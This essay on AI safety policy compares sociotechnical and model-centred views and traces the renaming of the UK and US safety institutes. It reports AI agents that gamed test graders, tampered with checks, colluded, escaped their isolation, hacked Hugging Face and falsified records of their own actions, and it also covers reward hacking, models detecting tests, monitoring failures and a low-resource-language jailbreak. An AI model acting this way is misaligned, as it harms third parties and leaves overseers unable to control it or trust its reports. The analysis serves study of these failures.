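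Access matters because developers and outsiders know different things. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published later, most of them entirely by outsiders. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers did. But only developers could report authoritatively on where their data came from or what conditions moderators worked in, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined.

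In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or satisfied a rule. Better tools for sharing information will therefore achieve little if nobody requires or rewards their use. Outside evaluators also need some independence. Weidinger and colleagues recommend keeping the tests that certify safety secret from developers, who could otherwise tune their systems to pass.

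### Slow, costly and soon out of date

Developers can reasonably object that they release models faster than anyone can study the people who use them. Bean and colleagues submitted their paper in May 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time all three companies' models were dated. Automated tests take hours and cost much less than user studies, so a developer can run them throughout training.

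*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on transportation, aerospace and drug development, where evaluators tie their measures to real-world performance, refine them repeatedly and rely on established institutions. The comparison helps less with speed, since AI models can change every few months and a drug's formula does not. Nobody has a good rule for which model updates call for a new study of users. STPA offers a partial answer, because analysts can check whether an update changes any of the scenarios they have already written. In the health service, they would have seen that the new model flagged twice as many conversations and known to look at the nurse's workload first.

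Cost is a good reason not to study everything. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that a full review may not be worthwhile when little is at stake. That seems right for an application whose worst failure is to reveal the plot of a television series, but the argument is much less convincing for medical advice. Weidinger and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and cost, and recommend combining quick automated tests with slower studies.

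Human studies are also harder to repeat, since no two groups of people behave the same way. But benchmarks are less stable than they appear. Yu and colleagues found that scores often vary with the wording of a prompt or a random setting in the software. A stable score also has limited use if it measures the wrong thing, as the exam questions did in Bean's study. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tries to make evaluations of human impact more repeatable, and calls for clear definitions of what each test measures and openness about how evaluators run it.

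In Bean's study, simulated people did not behave like real ones. If they did, they would solve most of these problems. Models are also imperfect judges. When Yu and colleagues had a language model grade answers to the teenagers, it matched an expert on 77% of 30 examples, and its errors came mostly where the expert had inferred something unstated. Simulations can narrow down what to test if somebody regularly checks them against real people.

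Even a large study of people can miss rare harms. With 600 answers in each group, as in Bean's study, chance can move a result near 40% by about four percentage points in either direction. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has a 55% chance of never appearing in 600 conversations. These limits are a reason to monitor systems after release. They are not a reason to rely on benchmarks instead, because benchmarks can miss the same harm for a different reason.

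The next model may well make a study's figures obsolete, but its scenarios and procedure remain usable. A health service could use the ten scenarios to test each major update with a few hundred volunteers while introducing it in one district. It could then withdraw the update if hospital records showed more patients arriving too late.

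## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the whole system

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry most about models that might work against the people using them, which none of the models in Bean and colleagues' medical study did. These researchers doubt that better clinics or contracts could make such a model safe. Since 2023, they and advocates of a sociotechnical approach have disagreed about how much safety depends on the model itself.

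In July 2023, while the UK government was planning the Bletchley summit, *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They wrote that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate, and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. Their claim covers potential dangers as well as current ones, so it goes further than asking social scientists to study bias while engineers deal with catastrophe.

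The question in their title matters because choosing a test also means choosing whom to protect. A company that tests whether its model helps people build weapons, but not whether it rejects job applicants unfairly, has made such a choice. Lazar said after a workshop on the subject that the best hope was to combine "deep technical work" with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power, according to Stanford Ethics in Society.

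### Why a model cannot recognize a fraud

The most precise argument for the system view is *AI safety is not a model property*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. Narayanan had presented some of the ideas to the US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC).

Their main example is phishing. A fraudulent email might mention an approaching project deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The text is that of an ordinary email, and the harm is in the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. The only way to ensure that the model refuses to write phishing emails would be to have it refuse to write any emails.

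Narayanan and Kapoor want most defenses against misuse to be where attackers use a model's output. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for an email with a deadline and a link, and 100 of them are criminals. If the requests look alike, a model that refuses half of them stops 50 criminals and turns away 4,950 honest people. A stricter model stops more criminals but still turns away 99 honest people for each one. An email scanner can do better because it can check the link.

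They would keep red teaming but change its purpose. Because testers will always find that someone can misuse a model, red teaming should identify what attackers can now do that they couldn't before, so that others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer has a reason not to look. If it discovers that its model can help hackers, it may be unable to prevent this and would then have to admit releasing the model anyway.

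Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly concerns misuse, and they say the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. They also accept that some outputs, such as images of child sexual abuse, are harmful however they are used. A reply published that May, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others outside it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Given Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions, the two essays differ less than their titles suggest.

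The phishing argument also depends on how much context the model has. A chatbot receives one request, but an agent that writes the email, builds the linked page and collects the passwords has most of the context the chatbot lacks.

### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

The glossary of the first full International AI Safety Report, published by 96 experts in January 2025, defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) replied that this definition confuses safety with reliability.

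High reliability is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. More accurate facial recognition is more dangerous when officials want to use it to persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast used in aviation can be wrong without endangering a flight, because crews receive new measurements on the way and train for sudden changes in the weather.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Engineers can only specify what a component must never do once they know where it will be used, and the makers of a general-purpose model do not know that. For many safety-critical uses, he would prefer simpler tools or no AI. He acknowledges that the experts recommended system safety methods, but complains that they left the recommendation out of their executive summary. The experts also found that technical assessments often miss hazards because test conditions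 differ from real ones. Dobbe accepts this finding too, so much of the disagreement is about what should follow from it.

His distinction is less of a problem for alignment research than for ordinary quality control, because alignment researchers ask what a model does reliably, which might include deceiving its supervisors.

Kroll and colleagues support the system view with disasters in which somebody knew about the danger beforehand. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in such cold weather raised the risk of failure. Managers at NASA and its contractor launched anyway. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department found in a test how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. A more accurate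 model would not have saved the bank, because the original one had correctly predicted the danger.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to raise concerns is not enough. An organization has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will decide the matter, or managers will reopen the argument each time. Appointing an official critic may achieve little, since experiments on teams have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues regard the dissent as a formality. Red teaming may also achieve little if executives can release a model regardless of what the testers find.

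These cases show that an organization can undermine a good component, but not how often this happens, because Kroll and colleagues chose organizations that failed. Others with the same habits may have avoided disaster. None of the disasters involved a component that had learned to get around its controls.

### What a model carries from one setting to another

Every copy of a model has the same learned parameters. If training has given the model a tendency to hide mistakes, a hospital, a bank and a power company that install it all get that tendency, and none of them can remove it by reorganizing its staff.

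Developers can produce such a tendency without intending to. Suppose they train a model on programming tasks and reward it whenever its program passes a set of tests. Tampering with the tests earns the same reward as writing a good program, so training strengthens both. If the developers then penalize the tampering they notice, training can favor tampering that is harder to notice, even though nobody instructed the model to deceive anyone.

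METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI for dangerous behavior, has collected cases of this kind. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) draws on companies' public documents, private reports from companies and its own tests. The examples of deceptive behavior include lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing methods that are less likely to be detected. METR found dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These companies have different managers and procedures, which suggests that the cause lies in the training methods they share. But they also share commercial pressures, so the cause could still be organizational.

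Concealment is a harder problem for system safety than unreliability, because controllers depend on accurate feedback. The sensors on Mars Polar Lander sent a false signal accidentally, but a model that has learned to conceal its actions can do something close to choosing the feedback most likely to satisfy an inspector. It can thereby disable the controls meant to make up for its faults.

Kroll and colleagues could answer that people conceal things too, and that safety researchers have studied this for decades. But a bank's employees have different backgrounds and loyalties, and one of them may report the others. A thousand agents running on one model may share the same tendency to conceal things, so having some check the others could add little protection.

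The latest International AI Safety Report describes models' growing ability to detect when they are being tested. This supports the worry about learned behavior, but it also makes tests of the model less trustworthy, because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so afterward. People who think the danger lies inside the model therefore have a strong reason to want monitoring and limits outside it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary distinctions. On that approach, where a danger comes from and where to stop it are separate questions.

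### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks they could not complete in the required way. They managed to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents later gained control of some of OpenAI's own research computers.

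Two METR researchers and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

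The agents' written reasoning was mostly about how to make cheating look legitimate to the program that scored the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that program. They already had the correct answers but expected the program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never included such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents had the relevant context, so the phishing argument does not explain this behavior. Their instructions permitted only one way of completing each task, and many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment or unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, though a few agents refused.

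Investigators found that some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in about 7% of the transcripts and always in small and obvious trials. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is less alarming than a plan to escape human control, but the records could still have misled someone relying on them.

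OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and traced the intrusion to its agents on July 20.

### What each explanation accounts for

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives reasons of both kinds. During a training run that contributed to the internal model, complex cheating became more common and training reinforced it. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased, which OpenAI believes began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

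But the company had also left these tests without the protections it uses for customers. It did not run its software for monitoring agents' written reasoning during the tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected service repaired and allowed the tests to resume.

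| What happened | Explanation from the model | Explanation from the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke the rules of their tasks | Training had rewarded similar cheating | OpenAI set tasks with no known solution and no safe way to give up |
| Agents with different tasks worked together | Cooperation carried over from team training | A shared service connected agents that OpenAI meant to isolate |
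| A few agents refused to take part | Unclear, since they ran on the same models | Unclear, since they worked under similar conditions |
| The attack continued for days | Agents were persistent and shared discoveries | Monitoring was off, and an early warning had not reached the right people |

The organization's failures best explain why the attack got so far, but they don't explain why the agents attempted it, since most software stops when it cannot complete a task. The setting also had a large effect on that attempt. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

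The May warning resembles the Challenger case, in which people knew of the danger but their knowledge did not determine the decision. The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had also been told its training approach could lead to a hacking incident, though such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time.

OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. A tendency that changes this much with the setup is hard to call a property of the model alone. Even that reduction may not be enough when a company runs very many agents.

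Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, and 1% of them would attempt an attack in the bare test setup. Suppose better training could make attempts ten times rarer. These figures are invented, except for the hundredfold reduction.

| Expected attempts | Test setup | Customer setup |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 300 | 3 |
| Better-trained model | 30 | 0.3 |

If the agents act independently, an average of three attempts still means a 95% chance of at least one. With both improvements, the chance falls to 26%. Even one attempt can be serious if the agent passes what it finds to the others, as happened in July. The company would therefore need both improvements and monitoring that could stop the first agent before the rest joined it. The two effects multiply in this example, so the danger can't be split into a percentage from the model and a percentage from the rest of the system, just as a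 field's area can't be split into a part from its length and a part from its width.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Nobody outside OpenAI has properly tested either explanation. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company on seven questions to examine, and none covered how training had produced the behavior or whether the safeguards were effective. They could not run the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they did not see the company's report before publication. OpenAI admits to failures in both training and management, which makes its account more credible, but it remains the main source for both explanations.

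The investigation had other limits. The researchers spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though the researchers stand by their conclusions.

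Even the internal model's 95% share does not by itself show that this model was unusually dangerous, because the investigators do not say how many of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents ran on each model. If OpenAI had started 19 times as many agents on the internal model as on GPT-5.6 Sol, a 95% share would mean that agents on either model were equally likely to take part.

Experiments could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could give the internal model solvable tasks under ordinary safeguards and see whether it still cheats. They could put other companies' models into a sealed copy of the July setup. If the internal model cheated everywhere and the others rarely did, that would support the explanation that the model was the cause. If most models joined an attack when their tasks were impossible and nobody was watching, the setup would look more important.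 Researchers could also retrain a copy of the internal model without rewarding cheating, then repeat the July test.

In LessWrong forum comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader complained that the investigators seemed unable to run experiments of this kind. Another argued that the benchmark's many impossible tasks were a significant cause in themselves. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would study both training and the conditions of use.

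Testing the organizational explanation requires records of who saw the May warning, who had the authority to stop the tests, and how many similar warnings had been false alarms. Experiments on models cannot provide this information. If staff received hundreds of false alarms a month, the company mainly needed a better way to sort warnings. If they received very few warnings, the failure to pass this one on is more serious.

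OpenAI has responded by addressing both the models and the system around them. It is training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. It has also set clearer rules about who can halt a test. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of advance commitment because nobody has to persuade others before the activity stops.

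### Whether the word excludes anything

NIST calls AI systems "inherently" sociotechnical. Railways, hospitals and spreadsheets are sociotechnical too, and a critic can object that a word that applies to every technology doesn't help an agency decide what to do. Data & Society's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, which advocates the approach, says the term is possibly "among the most misunderstood in AI policy".

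The sociotechnical idea applies to every technology, but it still rules out certifying a model as safe for every use without asking who will use it and how. Similarly, gravity acts on every bridge and does not distinguish one from another, but an engineer who ignores it will accept designs that should be rejected.

The losses that analysts name at the start also limit what they study. Kroll and colleagues explain that analysts include as much of a system's development, operation and management as they need to trace the paths to those losses. If the loss is damage to another company's computers, an analysis of OpenAI's tests must include the impossible tasks, the shared service, the monitoring and the path that warnings took through the company, but it can leave out the price of a ChatGPT subscription. Analysts would include commercial pressure if they could show that it had led managers to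 run the tests without monitoring.

This answers the objection for an engineer who specifies a loss, but not for an official who puts "sociotechnical" in a mission statement without specifying one. If a mandate states only that AI is sociotechnical, the agency can study almost anything or continue its existing tests.

### Adopting the word without sharing power

The other objection is that officials can adopt the language of social concern without changing any of their decisions. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, makes this criticism of official safety programs in general. In its founding paper for the AI Safety Institute, the UK government warned that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands. A 2023 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 29 nations, invoked democracy, dignity and human rights. Deepak P. found hardly any practical steps in either program to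 act on these statements.

Deepak P. gives the example of a woman whose job application is rejected by an AI system for reasons linked to race or gender. If the system gives no reasons, she may never find out, and she usually has to prove discrimination before anyone will act. At the time, the US government was requiring developers to share safety results with officials, which would not help her. Deepak P. fears that official approval of "safe AI" could give a harmful system a "veneer of safety". The word "sociotechnical" could have the same effect if an agency consulted people like her and then ignored them. Kroll and colleagues share this concern and cite research on participation, according to which meaningful involvement requires redistributing power as well as consulting people.

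One reply is that a sociotechnical test can protect people who had no part in designing it. A hospital that studies how patients understand a chatbot may prevent deaths even if no patient sits on its board. This is a good defense of the method, but the people affected still gain no power.

A second reply is that outsiders can quote official language back to the agencies that published it. Data & Society cites both NIST and the UK institute when it urges policymakers to take a sociotechnical approach. Quoting an agency can embarrass it and may persuade it, but does not oblige it to respond. Neither NIST's framework nor the UK paper gave the rejected applicant anything she could enforce.

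The objection is therefore right about much of the official record, though dropping the word "sociotechnical" would not give anyone more power. A better test of an institution is whether someone outside it can change a decision. Even Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff and far more influence than a job applicant, had no say in the safeguards for the OpenAI tests that put it at risk. It learned who had attacked it only after it had announced the intrusion.

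OpenAI could not have consulted every company that its agents might attack. A more workable arrangement would let a public body set conditions for dangerous tests and obtain the records when something goes wrong. In 2024 neither the UK nor the US institute had either power.

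## How the institutes' remits were rewritten, 2025 to 2026

On February 14, 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after the UK and the US declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, especially those with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal misuse.

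Kyle also said the institute's work would not change. This was mostly accurate, because bias had been a small part of that work. Bias had been a low priority, and the institute explicitly excluded it when it was renamed. The institute had already dropped the word "sociotechnical" in its first-year review, so the renaming cannot have been the cause.

### What the UK institute still studies

The AI Security Institute now describes its purpose as "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Neither "sociotechnical" nor "bias" appears in its description of itself. Five of the seven research areas it gives as examples concern what models can do or how to control them, and the other two concern people. Under "human influence", researchers study how AI could change people's views and reduce their autonomy. Under "societal resilience", they study how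 society can cope as hospitals, banks and other critical sectors adopt AI. Both areas were already in the research agenda the institute published in May 2025, three months after the renaming.

Christopher Summerfield, who had joined the institute to lead its work on societal impacts, is now one of its two research directors. He and colleagues at the institute and several universities published a study of political persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. In the study, nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

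The study measured people's opinions as well as the models' answers, so it was a sociotechnical evaluation, though it wasn't called one. It was also far larger than anything the institute had published on society before the renaming. The institute has also continued to study how people relate to chatbots. In a survey it reported in December 2025, a third of UK participants had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

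The institute's grants show a shift in emphasis toward alignment, the study of how to make models behave as intended. Societal resilience was one of four priorities in a £5 million fund that opened in March 2025. That July, the institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, nearly twice what the government had set aside in 2024 for research on systemic safety.

The institute therefore remained interested in how people use AI but stopped studying bias. Under the government's statement, its earlier test for bias in a model's career advice to teenagers would now be hard to justify, though it could easily justify studying whether the same model could manipulate them.

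### Three names for the American institute

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium a revised research agreement. *Wired* reported that NIST had removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of members, and had asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. NIST also removed tasks on authenticating content and labeling synthetic content, and asked one group to help expand America's global position in AI.

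These changes to the agreement replaced one concern about AI's effect on society with another, so the consortium's work was still not purely technical. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer about immigration is ideologically biased requires deciding what a neutral answer would be, and people disagree about that as much as they disagree about fairness.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security". The center kept its voluntary agreements with AI companies and its tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also took on evaluating foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

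In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: the adoption of AI across the US economy, an international environment that favors American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. The center could have good reasons to study people, since adoption and deployment both depend on them. For example, a bank will not keep using an AI system for long if its staff cannot tell when the system is wrong. But officials who want to increase adoption will look first for problems that put customers off, and an applicant whom the bank wrongly rejects may never find out why.

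NIST renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium on May 29, 2026, and said the new name reflected broader goals, including "AI measurement, innovation and adoption". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the renaming followed a recommendation in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and describes the change as part of a continuing move away from safety.

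One sentence in NIST's official notices shows the change in purpose. In 2023, NIST wanted measurement techniques to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". NIST (2026) kept most of the sentence but changed that phrase to "the development and use of AI".

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as far as the law allows. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea to the president's complaint in July 2025 that he did not like anything artificial. By October, CAISI was publishing guidance under its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

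### Seventeen areas of expertise become eleven

The consortium's invitation to new members, which NIST updated on October 20, 2026, lists 11 areas of expertise they could contribute. The 2023 notice listed 17. NIST removed seven and added one, security vulnerabilities. The other ten remain, with "super intelligence" replacing "AI" where it appeared. The presidential order explains that substitution but not the seven removals, since NIST could have changed "AI fairness" to "super intelligence fairness" instead of removing it.

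Work on an area may continue after the area is removed from the list. Red teaming is no longer listed, but it is one of the three levels of testing in NIST's ARIA program, and one of the consortium's six new task groups is developing tools for ARIA. The table lists each removed area with the nearest remaining one and any sign that related work continues.

| Removed from the list | Nearest remaining area | Sign of continuing work |
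|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Security vulnerabilities; testing and evaluation | ARIA includes it |
| AI safety | Security vulnerabilities | A task group covers chemical and biological security |
| Human-AI teaming and interaction | System deployment; psychometrics | ARIA's field tests observe people using applications |
| Socio-technical methodologies | System deployment; testing and evaluation | ARIA combines three levels of testing |
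| Trustworthy AI; responsible AI | Governance | NIST still publishes its AI Risk Management Framework |
| AI fairness | None | One task group has "bias effects" in its name |

Fairness is the subject least well covered by the work that replaced it. The group with "bias effects" in its name will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Its goal is to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. The group is not meant to find out whether an employer's model rejects qualified women, though analysts do need to know about a model's biases.

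The list can still affect who applies. In 2023, for example, a university laboratory that studies how nurses respond to warnings from an AI system could have offered expertise in human-AI teaming or socio-technical methodologies. It could now apply under "system deployment", but its researchers would have to guess that NIST wanted people like them, while researchers who find security flaws would not.

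The consortium plans to cover broader subjects than its list of expertise suggests. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a short summary of the May notice, lists health care, law enforcement and monitoring after deployment among the focus areas. Monitoring a police tool properly requires studying how officers use it. The focus areas also include authenticating digital content, which NIST had removed from the members' agreement 14 months earlier.

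### The risk management framework under revision

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which calls AI systems "inherently" sociotechnical, remained in place through these changes. In the AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, but did not ask it to remove the word "sociotechnical".

The word "sociotechnical" could therefore survive while some of the provisions that put it into practice disappear. Under the 2023 framework, a diverse team should inform decisions about risk, with examples of diversity that include disciplines and experience as well as demographics. An editor removing references to diversity might delete the whole provision. An organization would then have less reason to add a nurse or a sociologist to a team of engineers, even though the framework still described AI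 systems as sociotechnical. NIST could avoid this by deleting only the reference to demographics and keeping the requirement for varied expertise, although people of different ages or backgrounds also notice different problems.

On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions of version 1.0, which remains available with its sociotechnical wording. Outsiders can ask NIST in their comments to keep particular provisions, and NIST has changed the framework in response to comments before.

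### The international network

The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members agreed to work on research, testing, common guidance and the inclusion of countries at different levels of development. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. It now aims mainly to develop reliable and comparable ways of testing advanced AI.

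The network's members disagree about policy, but they can all agree that a test should give the same result in Ottawa and Tokyo. The US removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name and could not easily have stayed in a network devoted to safety, while Canada and Japan still have AI safety institutes.

Measurement can be broad. ARIA, for example, also measures how well an application serves its users. The members' joint tests of AI agents in 2025 covered fraud and leaks of private information as well as cybersecurity. The testers worked in several languages, which matters because a model that behaves well in English may behave differently in Swahili. But joint tests must be easy to repeat in many countries, which favors fixed tasks over long studies of a particular hospital or court.

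### The case for a narrower remit

A good argument for concentrating on security is that a government institute should do what others cannot. The UK institute can test models before release, and its staff can use secret information about weapons. A university has neither advantage but can study biased career advice with an ordinary chatbot account. Reuel and colleagues found that outside researchers already cover bias more broadly and rigorously than developers do. The UK also has regulators for discrimination and data protection, though neither specializes in advanced AI.

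The UK institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is a lot for a research body but not enough to examine every effect of AI on society. The UK government chose which effects to focus on, whereas NAIAC, a US advisory committee, had recommended a broad approach.

Lutnick's case for the American change was weaker, because the US institute had no power to censor anyone or stop a company from releasing a model. A better version of his argument is that voluntary guidance can gain legal force when others adopt it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, offered some legal protection to companies that followed NIST's risk framework, which could give them a reason to follow advice that Congress had never made compulsory. This supports writing guidance carefully, but it does not show that research on fairness should stop.

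### The case against it

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the scope of the UK's national AI institute. He warned that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. In the US, a researcher who worked with the consortium told *Wired* anonymously that ignoring these issues would expose ordinary users to discrimination by income or race.

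Two months before the renaming, the *Guardian* reported that an internal UK government assessment had found bias in a machine-learning program that checked welfare claims for fraud. The program wrongly singled out people from some age, disability and nationality groups more often than others. But it was not an advanced general-purpose model, so the institute would probably not have tested it under either name. The claimants needed a regulator or auditor with authority over the welfare department more than a different mission statement at the institute.

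The critics' better argument is that the institute has access to unreleased models. If a developer plans to sell a new model to thousands of employers, the institute may be the only outside body able to test it for discrimination before they use it. University researchers would have to wait until the model was on sale. The same early access that justifies the institute's work on weapons would also make a test for bias more useful, and a few such tests would cost little compared with a long study of society.

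Security and bias also overlap. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with relatively little training data, such as Zulu. When they could try each request in several of these languages, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave usable help with 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is old now, but the example shows that unequal treatment of languages can be a security flaw. The model was less safe for Zulu speakers, and anyone with translation software could exploit the weakness. A security institute therefore has to look for such differences, even if it doesn't call them bias.

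### Whether the work went with the word

The best American evidence that sociotechnical work can continue after the term is dropped comes from the response to the Hugging Face break-in. In October 2026, NIST's center and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers technical controls and monitoring, but also whether staff are ready to respond, when a company should resume a test, and whom it should tell about an incident.

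Several of the practices address failures in OpenAI's July tests. Companies should verify and strengthen containment before resuming agents' activity, whereas OpenAI had repaired only one service before letting its tests resume. Companies should also coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Early contact would have helped Hugging Face, but OpenAI first had to discover the attack, so the practices on monitoring matter too.

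An engineer trained in Leveson's methods would recognize the guidance as describing a control structure that includes people and organizations as well as software. It is more sociotechnical than most of what the US institute published under its original name. The guidance is voluntary, and it protects other companies better than it protects members of the public.

The center also studies social questions when the administration's goals call for it. In September 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, with American ones. Besides the models' skills and security, it examined how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives and how quickly people were downloading the models, both of which a purely technical test would have left out.

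The reorganization may have interrupted more of the consortium's work than any change of vocabulary did. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, NIST said that much of the earlier work would continue but that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" only that August. NIST also had to restart the task group on chemical and biological security, a subject the administration considers important. If work on that subject had lapsed, a lapse in work on fairness would not by itself show that officials had singled fairness out.

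Outsiders cannot measure how much was lost because NIST has published so little about the consortium's work. FedScoop found no public records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. In 2023, NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent", but the 2026 invitation omits that promise, and NIST now offers the complete list of activities only to members. The revised agreement limits members' public comments about the consortium to a statement written by NIST and requires them to submit opinion articles to NIST for clearance, so a member would need NIST's permission to say publicly that its fairness project had been canceled.
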